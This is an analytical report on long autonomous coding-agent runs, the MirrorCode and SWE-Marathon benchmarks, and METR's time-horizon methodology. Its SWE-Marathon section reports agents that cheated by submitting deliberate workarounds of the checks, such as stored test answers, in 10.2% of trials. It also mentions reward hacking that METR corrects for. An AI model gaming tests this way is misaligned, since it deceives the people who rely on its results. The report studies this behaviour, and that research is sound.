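| Project | Model | Run time | Agents | Tokens | Cost | Lines of code | Human part during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design tool, OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | About 25 hours | One main session | 13 million | Not given | About 30,000 | None reported |
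| Browser, Cursor | GPT-5.2 | Close to a week | Hundreds at once | "Trillions", not split by run | Not given | Over 1 million | None after the start |
| C compiler, Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Two weeks; active hours not given | 16 | 2 billion read, 140 million written | Just under $20,000 | 100,000 | Adding and changing tests |
| vinext, Cloudflare | Claude; version not given | Under a week | Over 800 sessions; number at once not given | Not given | About $1,100 | Not given | Setting tasks, regular correction |
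| Bun in Rust, Anthropic | Mainly Claude Fable 5, pre-release | 11 days | Up to 64 | 5.9 billion new input, 72 billion re-read, 690 million written | About $165,000 | Over 1 million added | Monitoring on most days |
| SQLite, Cursor (cheapest mix) | Claude Opus 4.8, Composer 2.5 | Over 4 hours; total not given | Not given | Total not given | $1,339 | 4,645 | Not given |

Token counts are hard to compare because an agent rereads the record of its run at every step, and developers don't all count this the same way. *Cross-Platform Application Migration to HarmonyOS* (2026) gives an unusually precise breakdown for a run in August, in which agents moved the news-reading app NetNewsWire to Huawei's operating system. They processed 1.87 billion tokens, over 140 times the 13 million for OpenAI's design tool, in less clock time. But 97.3% of those tokens were rereading. Without them, the total is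 about 50 million, roughly four times OpenAI's figure, which may well leave out rereading too.

Agent counts can also be misleading. The NetNewsWire run used 86 subagents and took 17.9 hours, or 13.8 excluding idle periods. The agents worked for a combined 16.9 hours, so on average just over one was working at a time during those 13.8 hours.

### What one run can prove

A successful run is worth knowing about because it proves that a particular set of models, instructions and tests could produce a particular product at least once. Before February 2026, few people would have expected agents to write a compiler that could build Linux, and Carlini was surprised to see it so early in the year. But a single success is weak evidence of how often further attempts would work, because developers choose which runs to publish.

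Carlini gives more of this background than most. Carlini has repeated the compiler test with each model in the Claude 4 series. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any big real project. These failures suggest that the Opus 4.6 result reflects progress in the model and not only luck, though Carlini was presumably also getting better at running the test.

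Lin also reports failures. With Grok 4.5, the old harness got so badly out of control on the SQLite task that Cursor paused it before the second hour. Cursor had also wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparison, but replaced it with GPT-5.5 because Sol kept going into runaway spirals. Cursor had a reasonable argument for the replacement, since adjusting the instructions for one model alone would have made the comparison unfair, but it means the new harness's perfect record covers only the combinations Cursor kept.

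Even an accurate success rate wouldn't apply to a job with less preparation behind it. Faulkner attributes vinext to good documentation, an extensive test suite, a solid underlying build tool and a capable model, all available at once. Cloudflare copied tests directly from the Next.js project, whose developers had written thousands. Bun's test suite had a million individual checks, and because the tests were in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, they worked just as well on the Rust version. The $1,100 and the $165,000 exclude all of that earlier work. A company that wants a new internal system but has only a rough idea of how it should behave would have to write the specification and the tests first.

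The SQLite runs weaken this objection somewhat, because the agents succeeded without seeing the tests. But they did have 835 pages describing how the program should behave, and very few software projects start with a description that detailed.

The agents' training data may also have included the original programs' code. Carlini describes the C compiler as a clean-room implementation because Claude had no internet access during the work. Programmers normally use that term when the people writing the new version have never seen the original code. Claude's training data very probably included the code of free compilers such as GCC, and the training data for the models in Cursor's experiment probably included SQLite's. Faulkner treats this prior exposure as an advantage and notes that material about Next.js appears throughout the training data.

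Sumner wanted the same Bun in another language, so the agents were meant to follow an existing product. Their result is weak evidence that agents could design a successful new kind of program, and fewer runs of that sort have been documented. *Harness-of-Harness* (Hu, 2026) describes a run of several days in which agents built a shooting game with its own storyline over more than 70 rounds of planning, coding and testing. The game had no original to match. Its developers describe the story as coherent and the visuals as polished, but no test suite can settle either claim.

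Lines of code are a poor substitute for such judgments. Cursor's accounts of the browser's size differ. Lin wrote of over a million lines, while nindalf quotes the chief executive as announcing more than three million. In the jcc run, an agent accidentally saved a 74,107-line file that the compiler had generated, and the line count jumped without any new work on the compiler.

The SQLite experiment gives the clearest comparison because the products had to do the same thing. With Fable 5 as the planner, both harnesses eventually passed every test, but the old one used 64,305 lines of code and the new one used 9,908. Counts of saved changes were just as misleading as line counts. Using Grok 4.5, the old harness saved 68,000 changes in two hours, about 70 times the new one's pace, but the agents were mostly interfering with each other's work. They built three separate packages for SQL, the language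 of database queries, and made 7,771 conflicting edits to a single file.

Duration isn't much better as a measure. Bill Chen, an engineer at OpenAI, told Fortune that the length of the tasks an AI can finish alone is strong evidence of its intelligence and generality. That is doubtful if length means run time, because the Fable 5 combination passed about two-thirds of the SQLite tests within an hour, while the browser was still incomplete after a week.

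Nearly everyone who published these accounts had a commercial interest in the results. Chen's employer made the model that built the browser, Choi works for OpenAI, and Carlini and Sumner work for Anthropic. Cursor sells coding agents. Cloudflare doesn't sell Claude, but it wants websites built with Next.js to move to its servers. These interests don't make the figures false, and Carlini's own list of the compiler's faults is more damaging than the outside review. But they probably affect which projects get written up and what goes in the headline.

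Outsiders can correct for some of this when they have the product. nindalf needed only a list of dependencies to challenge claims about the browser, and kiriz could compare Sumner's story with when changes arrived. Outsiders can check the formalised proof of Fermat's Last Theorem most fully, because a proof checker verifies every step and nobody has to trust Anthropic that it is correct. But even a perfect finished product contains no record of abandoned attempts. Measuring how often agents succeed requires a set of tasks fixed in advance, with the failures counted. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) describes a benchmark of this kind, in which agents rebuild whole programs without access to the source code.

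## Benchmarks that give agents days and large budgets

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Its organisers run each model several times on every task, so outsiders can learn how often agents succeed and which programs they fail on. Outsiders can't learn either from a single success such as Carlini's compiler.

Cost has been the main obstacle to long runs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that many coding benchmarks allow about $1 to $10 of computing per task, and that runs last minutes or hours at most. An agent that has to stop at $10 might be able to do much more with a larger budget. Two benchmarks from June 2026, MirrorCode and SWE-Marathon, allow much larger budgets.

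### Copying a program without seeing its code

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, built MirrorCode with METR. The benchmark has 25 programs for agents to rebuild, including small Unix utilities, tools for biologists, interpreters for programming languages, and cryptography and compression software.

The agent receives the program's documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run but whose code it can't read. If the program is a calendar utility, for example, the agent can run the original for February 2100, see that it prints 28 days, and conclude that its own version needs the leap-year rule for century years. Sumner's agents could read Bun's code and translate it file by file, but in MirrorCode, as Epoch AI points out, the agent has to devise a structure for the entire program.

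Each program comes with hundreds or thousands of tests. To pass one, the agent's copy must print exactly what the original prints, including error messages. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden from the agent, so a copy that merely stores the answers to the visible tests will fail the hidden ones. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only when the copy passes every test.

Scoring takes place in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program, so a copy that secretly calls the original fails. The agent also has no internet access, so it can't look up the source code or download ready-made packages like the ones Cursor's agents downloaded for their browser. Epoch AI also explicitly told agents to cheat, and none succeeded on the current version of the benchmark.

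The agent works in a simple harness with a command line, a text editor and a tool that scores the current version on the visible tests. The harness compacts the record of the agent's work when the context window fills up. In the original study, Epoch AI and METR allowed a billion tokens per attempt on all but the largest programs and set no time limit. The public leaderboard now allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. This token limit is about five times what Carlini's 16 agents read in two weeks.

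### Gotree and the 19-day run

Epoch AI reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a collection of more than 40 commands for working with evolutionary trees, in 14 hours at a cost of $251. The original has about 16,000 lines of code. The benchmark's developers estimate that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks for the same job, but this range doesn't come from timing anyone doing the work.

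Gotree remains unsolved under MirrorCode's rule, which requires a copy to pass every test. The best copies passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing one unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates. Epoch AI calls this near-perfect, which seems fair, because a pass mark of 100% is extremely strict with so many tests. An agent with a 99.9% chance of passing each test would pass all 2,001 only about 14% of the time, assuming the tests were independent.

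The MirrorCode paper reports that both Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rebuilt gotree in several programming languages, for $100 to $400 (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 466*).

The longest run that Epoch AI has publicised lasted 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600. In its announcements, Epoch AI doesn't name the model or the program that the model was copying, or say whether the copy passed its tests. The copy probably failed, because Epoch AI describes the task as one of the largest in the benchmark, and The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that no model solved any of the large tasks.

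One of the paper's findings, which Clark also quotes, seems to contradict this. The paper says Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl, an Apple configuration language with 61,000 lines of code. But it says the same of gotree, and that copy failed a test, so the copy of pkl may have fallen just short as well. Pkl may also not belong to the group Epoch AI classes as large.

The run's 19-day length is a poor measure of what the agent achieved. It cost less than $6 an hour, compared with about $18 for gotree, so the agent may have spent much of the time waiting for slow tests or a slow model. The current leaderboard has a one-week limit, so this run would have timed out.

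### First scores and the current leaderboard

In the first results, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. The Decoder reports that every model reliably rebuilt small programs such as uuid, and that even failed copies typically passed at least 90% of their tests. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and rebuilt only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

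The results look better if only the best attempt at each program counts. According to the passages Clark quotes, 17 of the 25 programs (68%) had at least one perfect run, and another four had a run that passed more than 99% of the tests. A company that published only its best run on each program could truthfully report those figures without telling readers that the best model failed 44% of the time.

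The remaining four programs never reached 99%. Agents struggled most with ruff, which checks and reformats Python code. They also had particular trouble with a mathematics package and a library that verifies the senders of emails. Size alone doesn't explain which programs are hard. Clark lists one target at 87,000 lines, more than pkl, although it only selects and reorders the columns of a data table.

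The 56% score dates from June 2026 and is not comparable with scores on the current leaderboard. Epoch AI has since dropped the small programs, which every model could rebuild. It now tests each model on the 15 medium and large programs, three times in each of two programming languages, for a total of 90 runs. The second language is usually Ada, which few programmers use. A model could therefore be better than Opus 4.7 and still score lower. Each of the 15 programs is worth almost seven percentage points, so small gaps between models mean little.

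Newer models have since overtaken the ones in the first results. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 164 on an Epoch AI index that combines software engineering benchmarks, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra leads the general index. These scores can't be converted into a share of MirrorCode programs solved.

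### What the models may remember

All the target programs are open source, so the models have probably read their code during training. An agent that seems to work out how gotree behaves might partly be recalling the source code. The same objection applies to Carlini's compiler and Cursor's copy of SQLite, but MirrorCode's developers tried to test it.

Epoch AI screened the target programs for evidence that models had memorised them, then compared its findings with the agents' results. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no evidence of memorisation and failed to rebuild some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation doesn't dominate the results but may contribute to them.

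The evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion. If agents can rebuild programs they show no sign of having memorised, they don't need to recite code to succeed. Their failures on memorised programs also show that recall isn't enough. But those programs may be harder, since famous programs tend to be both big and widely copied. Memory could still have helped the agents get further on them.

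This kind of screen also can't rule out vaguer forms of memory. A model that can't reproduce any of gotree's code might still have learned how the program's commands fit together, or which file formats biologists use. Using such background knowledge isn't cheating, since human experts rely on it too, but it makes the result a weaker guide to how an agent would handle a program unlike anything in its training data.

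Making agents write in a different language from the original reduces the value of exact recall. Gotree is written in Go, so a model that remembered its code could copy it when working in Go but would have to translate it when working in Ada. Epoch AI has also kept three of the 25 programs secret. This stops developers from training models on those tasks, but models may still have seen the programs' code if it was already public. A cleaner test would use programs that weren't public before the model's training ended.

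### Twenty jobs in SWE-Marathon

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of work. In eight of its 20 tasks, the agent rebuilds or translates existing software, for example by moving the server management system Kubernetes from Go to Rust. In five, it builds its own version of a commercial or social product, such as Slack or Excel. Another five involve machine learning, such as training a language model that must fit into 32 megabytes. The last two are optimisation problems.

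The researchers estimate that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours for each task. Agents get 2 to 10 hours, depending on the task, and nobody tells them the limit. Most tasks include some visible tests, but stricter hidden tests determine the result. Some of these hidden tests measure speed as well as correctness. For four of the product tasks, a separate AI agent also operates the finished application on screen, and the work must pass both this agent's review and the ordinary tests.

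Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and harness in 100 trials each, with five trials per task. No combination passed more than 30% of its trials. With 100 trials, chance alone could easily move a score near 30% by about five points. The real uncertainty is larger because trials of the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

The median trial used 7.6 million tokens and the largest used 877.4 million, less than a tenth of what MirrorCode's leaderboard allows. Nearly all of these tokens came from rereading, and the models wrote only about 0.5% of them. Token use also depended heavily on the harness. With GPT-5.5, the median was 0.4 million tokens in Terminus 2, a simple open-source harness, and 4.8 million in OpenAI's Codex.

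Trials that used more tokens were not more successful. When the researchers ranked the trials within each task by token use, the fifth that used the fewest passed 11.3% of the time and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%. In a task to convert and speed up robot-control software, successful trials used a median of 2.2 million tokens and failed ones 9 million. An agent that is stuck keeps using tokens while one that has finished stops, so these figures don't show that a larger budget is useless.

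The same caution applies to two other patterns. Terminus 2 succeeded in none of the 71 scored trials in which it summarised its history, and in 8.9% of those without a summary. Claude Code's success rate fell from 41.9% to 3.2% as it made longer series of identical tool calls. Summaries may lose important details, as Chen found with rules, but agents also need them more often on jobs that are already going badly. Repeating the same call is probably more a result of being stuck than a cause of it.

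### Why the agents failed

Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the records of failed trials from ten of the 20 tasks and choose a main cause for each failure. They excluded test-system crashes and unclear cases, leaving 526 failures.

| Main cause | Failed trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The submitted work didn't function properly | 219 | 41.6% |
| The agent ran out of time | 165 | 31.4% |
| The agent tried to cheat | 81 | 15.4% |
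| The agent stopped too early | 40 | 7.6% |
| The agent checked its own work poorly | 21 | 4.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, failures often come from poor self-checking, stopping early and agents declaring a task infeasible, but the categories for poor checking and early stopping make up less than 12% of the table. The researchers add that 524 of the 526 failures showed some weakness in checking, and that better testing could plausibly have exposed the fault. That is true of almost any program that fails a test, so it explains little about why these agents failed. The time limit is a more specific explanation. Nearly a third of the failures were timeouts, and some of those agents might have finished given a week.

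The classification has other limits. GPT-5.5 judged some of its own trials, and none of the ten tasks was a product clone. A trial with any sign of cheating was also counted only as cheating, even if its code was broken.

In 10.2% of the benchmark's 1,300 trials, the agent cheated by submitting work that contained a deliberate way around the checks, such as stored answers to the tests. The rate was 26% for GPT-5.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. The checks caught all 132 cases that the researchers identified, and none earned a pass. The true rate may be higher, because a trick that left no trace would not have been counted.

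With weaker checks, some of those trials would have counted as successes. Desai and colleagues cite research finding that over 15% of tasks in five other benchmarks had checks that agents could exploit. They also criticise MirrorCode for relying on a single checking method. This seems less serious for MirrorCode than for most benchmarks, because its agents never have access to the environment where scoring happens. A single method would be a bigger problem for a Slack clone, where matching the expected data doesn't guarantee that the interface is usable.

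### What the agents had to work with

The scores from the two benchmarks look far apart, even though Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 took both.

| | MirrorCode | SWE-Marathon |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 25 programs | 20 jobs |
| Time limit per attempt | None at first; now 7 days | 2 to 10 hours |
| Token limit per attempt | 1 billion at first, except on the largest programs; now 10 billion | None stated |
| Condition for success | Every test passed | Every required check passed, including speed or screen checks on some tasks |
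| Best result in June 2026 | 56% | Under 30% |

Agents had much more time in MirrorCode, and its first results included small programs that every model could rebuild, so the two benchmarks' results can differ without either being wrong. Both benchmarks supplied things that ordinary projects usually lack, which matters more than this difference to anyone considering delegating a job.

The most valuable of these is a precise description of the result. A MirrorCode agent that is unsure what a command should do can run the original and find out in seconds. SWE-Marathon's instructions set out acceptance criteria, and reviewers checked that these matched the hidden tests. A person has also written a solution to each task, so the job is known to be possible. Customers, by contrast, rarely know exactly what they want at the start, and they may change their minds after seeing the first version. A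 programmer working for them has to ask questions, settle disagreements and sometimes conclude that the request can't be met.

A commenter on Epoch AI's newsletter made a stronger version of this argument about MirrorCode, saying that most of the target programs are collections of standard functions with little overall architecture, so an agent can finish them one small piece at a time. Gotree, which has 40 or more commands, fits that description fairly well. It may be closer to METR's thousand separate mathematics problems than you would expect from its 16,000 lines of code. But its commands still have to share a way of reading and storing trees, which the agent had to design without seeing the original code.

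In other respects, the benchmarks are harder than ordinary work. MirrorCode's agents can't use the internet or ready-made packages, and nobody answers their questions. Most companies would accept a program that failed one of 2,001 tests and fix the fault later. SWE-Marathon's agents didn't know their deadline, which an employee with a week's work normally would.

Neither benchmark is strong evidence of how well agents can change a product that already has customers, which is a large part of professional programming. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) tests this with ten tasks from private code licensed from companies, such as correcting bills, calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system. The solutions aren't on the public internet, and the agent has to follow each company's rules. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest success rate, at 38.8%. Ten tasks are too few for a reliable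 estimate, and the result doesn't show whether the unfamiliar code or the company-specific rules caused more of the failures.

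## How agent work is converted into human hours

Nobody timed an engineer rebuilding gotree, so its human time is an estimate, as are the 40 to 400 hours given for SWE-Marathon's tasks. Estimates are normal for long jobs, because measuring a ten-week job means paying several people to do it, since people work at different speeds. An agent's work can be converted into human hours by timing people on the same task, asking an expert for an estimate, or having a language model estimate the time from the record of the run.

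### Timing, expert estimates and transcripts

Timing people gives the best evidence, but METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that only 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. If the invoice repair truly takes 30 minutes, it would not be unusual for one programmer to need 10 minutes and another 90. Averaging several attempts reduces the error.

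Experts can estimate the length of a job that nobody would pay to repeat. METR compared such estimates with the times people later recorded on the same tasks, and concluded that 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Estimates are only slightly less accurate than a single timed attempt, and far cheaper. But the comparison covers only tasks that somebody finished, and none of METR's tasks at the time took longer than 30 hours. Nobody is likely to check Sumner's estimate that a small team would need a full year to translate Bun, and it could be much less accurate.

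The third method starts from the transcript, the full record of the run. For the invoice job, a second model would read the instruction, tool calls, error messages and changed lines, then estimate how long a competent programmer would have needed. A company can do this cheaply for every run its agents make, including unusual jobs that no benchmark covers. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. METR also has a note on estimating time savings this way, which it labelled exploratory.

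That caution is sensible because a transcript records what the agent did, and a person might have taken a different route. If an agent spends two hours pursuing a wrong explanation for a bug, the model may rate the problem as hard, even though a programmer who knew the code would have gone straight to the fault. Somebody also has to test the model's estimates against timed tasks before trusting them, so this method still depends on the first.

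Human-equivalent time also differs from time saved, since people still have to write instructions and check the result. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) notes that estimating how much AI speeds people up requires much richer data than a time horizon, such as screen recordings or logs from the code editor Cursor.

### METR's method, step by step

METR's time horizon relies mainly on timing people as they do the tasks, with expert estimates where timings are missing. Its January 2026 collection has 228 tasks, which take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. Sixty-six are very short, and five are machine learning research problems from a set called RE-Bench. A program scores each result as a pass or a failure.

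First, METR pays professionals, whom it calls baseliners, to do the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to work as quickly as possible. Each task typically gets about four attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian.

METR then drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root. If three programmers fix the invoice program in 20, 30 and 45 minutes, the product is 27,000 and its cube root is 30, so the task counts as 30 minutes long. One very slow attempt raises the geometric mean less than it raises an ordinary average. If the slowest programmer had taken four hours, the geometric mean would be 52 minutes and the ordinary average 97.

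Next, METR runs each agent on every task several times (six in its current procedure). Some agents pass by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task, so METR searches for suspicious runs, and several reviewers check them and correct the scores.

The last step is to fit a curve that links task length to the agent's chance of success:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

Here *t* is the human time for a task and *p* is the agent's chance of completing it. METR chooses *h* and *β* separately for each agent so that the curve matches the agent's passes and failures as closely as possible. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope, *β*, sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer.

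Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.7. With that slope, the odds of success double each time the task length halves. They are 1 to 1 at 16 hours, 2 to 1 at 8 hours (a 67% chance) and 4 to 1 at 4 hours (80%), so the agent's 80% horizon is about 4 hours. The general formula for a success rate *p* is:

horizon at *p* = h × 2^(−ln(p / (1 − p)) / β)

For a 99% success rate, the same agent's horizon would be only about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

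Real curves can be flatter than this one. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon of 12 hours. The shorter figure matters more to a company that needs an agent to succeed four times out of five.

METR also limits the influence of similar tasks. It sorts the collection into about 80 families, and a task from a family of four counts half as much as a task in a family of its own. To calculate a confidence interval, it redraws the families, tasks and attempts at random many times, repeats the fit each time and measures how much the horizon varies. The interval therefore shows roughly how different the horizon might have been with another set of tasks of the same kind.

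METR learns more from adding tasks than from adding runs of the same task, because a second attempt usually repeats the first result. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if the runs on each task were independent, an agent would pass every attempt or fail every attempt in about 60% of cases, but it does so in 83%.

### From one hour to a working week

METR introduced the method in March 2025 with 170 tasks and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it expanded the set to 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or longer, up from 14. The table shows the 50% horizons on both sets, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

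| Model | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 minutes (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes (28–94) | 60 minutes (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 minutes (48–165) | 121 minutes (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes (44–144) | 101 minutes (58–170) |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes (68–281) | 214 minutes (117–480) |
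| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes (110–1,268) | 320 minutes (170–729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not given | About 12 hours (5.3–66 hours) |

The new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones, so measured progress became faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The doubling time therefore depends partly on which tasks METR includes, even when the models are largely the same.

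In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, a penalty for steep slopes that had made every curve a little too flat. Removing the penalty reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The Opus 4.6 estimate in the table includes this correction, but the others predate it.

By then, the best models were nearing the limit of what the task collection could measure. This is why METR issued the warning about measurements above 16 hours in May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, there are few harder ones left for finding where its success rate drops below 50%, and small changes to the curve move the horizon by many hours.

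With the much longer tasks of the November update, recent models reached time horizons of about a working week, though they did worse on the judgment-heavy tasks METR added at the same time. Faisal, citing The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which means tenfold growth in a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* calculates that the original study's doubling time of seven months meant growth of about 3.3 times a year.

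A horizon of a working week fits the earlier measurements fairly well. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of a little over five hours, and a tenfold increase would give just over 50 hours a year later. But the new doubling time of about 110 days isn't good evidence that progress has sped up or slowed down, because it lies between two of METR's January estimates (131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024) and METR has changed the tasks since then.

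### Whose hours they are

The people METR times on its tasks, called baseliners, know their field but not the particular project. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* gives the example of speeding up a program with graphics chips. Someone who already knew the code might finish sooner than a baseliner, while someone new to graphics chips would take longer. METR accepts that its times probably overstate how long an expert would need in an ordinary job, but says the agents are new to the project too.

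This answer is useful to a company deciding between an agent and a freelancer, but less so to one whose own engineers have maintained a program for ten years, because the agent's horizon would be shorter if measured in those engineers' hours.

METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the other 26. Across the whole collection, experts estimated the times for only 29% of tasks. A 12-hour horizon therefore depends much more on estimates than a one-hour horizon, which depends mostly on measurements.

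Errors in those estimates probably don't cancel out. The tasks with the longest estimates include some that are truly long and some that METR overestimated, while tasks it underestimated rank lower. The longest estimates are therefore too high on average, which raises the horizons of the best models. METR tried to measure this effect by adding artificial errors to the task lengths, seeing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. The result suggests that the 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 should be 25% to 40% lower. The method is very uncertain, because adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

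In a simpler test, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight hours long. Recent models' horizons fell by only 10% to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so a few greatly exaggerated task lengths can't account for the high results.

The small number of hard tasks affects the horizon estimate at least as much as errors in their lengths. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. When METR recalculated the horizon without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few RE-Bench problems. Opus 4.6 always solved one that involves training a small chatbot, which Opus 4.5 had always failed.

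The public tasks might have appeared in Opus 4.6's training data, so METR asked Anthropic, which said it hadn't trained on them. Opus 4.6 is also especially good at optimisation problems of this kind in general. METR therefore suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. The lower estimate of 7 hours 11 minutes is still within the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

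METR also ignores attempts in which the baseliner failed. Suppose four programmers try a task, and two finish in three hours while the other two give up after eight. METR records three hours, although a typical programmer would need longer. The forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

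This correction raises the horizons, while METR's correction for errors in task lengths lowers them, and the two are of similar size for Opus 4.6. The corrections come from separate analyses with different assumptions, so simply combining them would be wrong. But they make it harder to argue that METR's horizons are obviously too high or too low.

People also succeed less often on longer tasks, so an agent with a 50% success rate on a very long task might already match them. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that horizons with a fixed success rate probably understate progress and that agents should be compared with people instead. The horizon in its title is more than 800,000 years. It concedes that such estimates are quite sensitive to the human results and that METR needs better human data. For now, measuring horizons at a fixed 50% success rate is cruder but gives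 much more stable results.

METR sometimes points to similar exponential trends in other kinds of work as support for its results. A critic writing on Transformer objects that many of the human completion times in those other areas are guesses by the people who labelled the tasks, and that AI companies train heavily for all of these benchmarks. If so, the trends could share the same errors, which would make their agreement weaker evidence for METR's results.

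### Straight lines and splines

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of task length lowers an agent's log odds of success by the same amount, whether the task grows from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen. METR had no deep theoretical reason for choosing this curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to a well-known collection of math puzzles solved by programming, calls it "a convenient functional form". The paper also tried a curve in which success decays exponentially with the time a human needs for the task. The two curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar time horizons.

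The choice of curve matters more near the longest tasks in METR's collection. Even strong agents occasionally fail very easy tasks. METR's curve gives such failures almost no probability, so they flatten the fit when they occur. When METR refitted the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the assumed results were better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

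The 80% horizon is especially fragile because METR reads it off the same curve as the 50% horizon. That curve has only two adjustable numbers, so an agent that improves on tasks it usually fails can end up with a lower 80% horizon. METR says in its note on limitations that a more flexible curve would be better. It didn't use one because the 80% figure was "kind of an afterthought" and because it wanted a method people could easily understand.

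METR later tried about a dozen alternatives to its original curve fit on Opus 4.6. Reasonable choices changed the model's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2, generally within the published intervals. One of the simplest alternatives, which kept the original curve but gave every agent the same slope, was best at predicting results on task families left out of the fit.

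Nguyen and Fithian took that version as their starting point in October 2026 and replaced the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to fit the data. METR had tried splines without success, but it had fitted a separate one to each agent. Nguyen and Fithian fitted one spline to all 26 agents, assuming that human time relates to difficulty in the same way for each. On task families left out of the fit, both of their versions did better than the one they started from on all 12 measures of accuracy.

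The spline relating task length to difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In METR's collection, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an agent than one that takes three. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with length. Increasing an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases look the same size on METR's chart.

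This criticism affects the estimates for older models more than those for recent ones. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o, and some of the new estimates for these agents fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For an agent with a horizon of several hours, the straight line was already a good approximation.

Nguyen and Fithian also give METR's chart some support. They score each agent's general ability from its results on all the tasks, without converting those results to human time. After rescaling, these scores nearly match METR's published horizons. The original chart may therefore be a good record of how ability has grown, even where its values in minutes are wrong.

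They also warned that difficulty, which rises fairly steadily with human time up to about 30 hours, may not keep doing so for longer tasks. If week-long tasks were hardly more difficult for agents than two-day ones, horizons could jump from two days to a week with little real improvement. METR's update a month later reaches that range, so its "working week" depends on a part of the curve that statisticians outside METR have had little time to examine.

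### Errors that leave the trend intact

In the discussion under *How to game the METR plot*, one commenter noted that the interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and argued that there wasn't enough data for reliable conclusions. Another replied that many different curves fit the data and still produce exponential growth. Both can be right, because the first was talking about one model's horizon and the second about the trend.

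METR treats each human time as exact, even when it comes from one or two attempts or from an estimate. In a check from November 2026, ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons and the doubling time. This made the confidence intervals of the horizons 14% wider. AI wrote almost all of the code for the check, and others can inspect it.

A systematic error had a much larger effect. If METR's baseliners as a group were faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individuals differ from each other, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The 12 hours for Opus 4.6 could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

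The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because scaling all the human times by the same factor doesn't change how fast the horizons double. If the human times are all twice as long as they should be, for example, horizons that METR reports as two, four and eight hours are really one, two and four hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error shifts the date at which agents reach a given horizon by only about four months.

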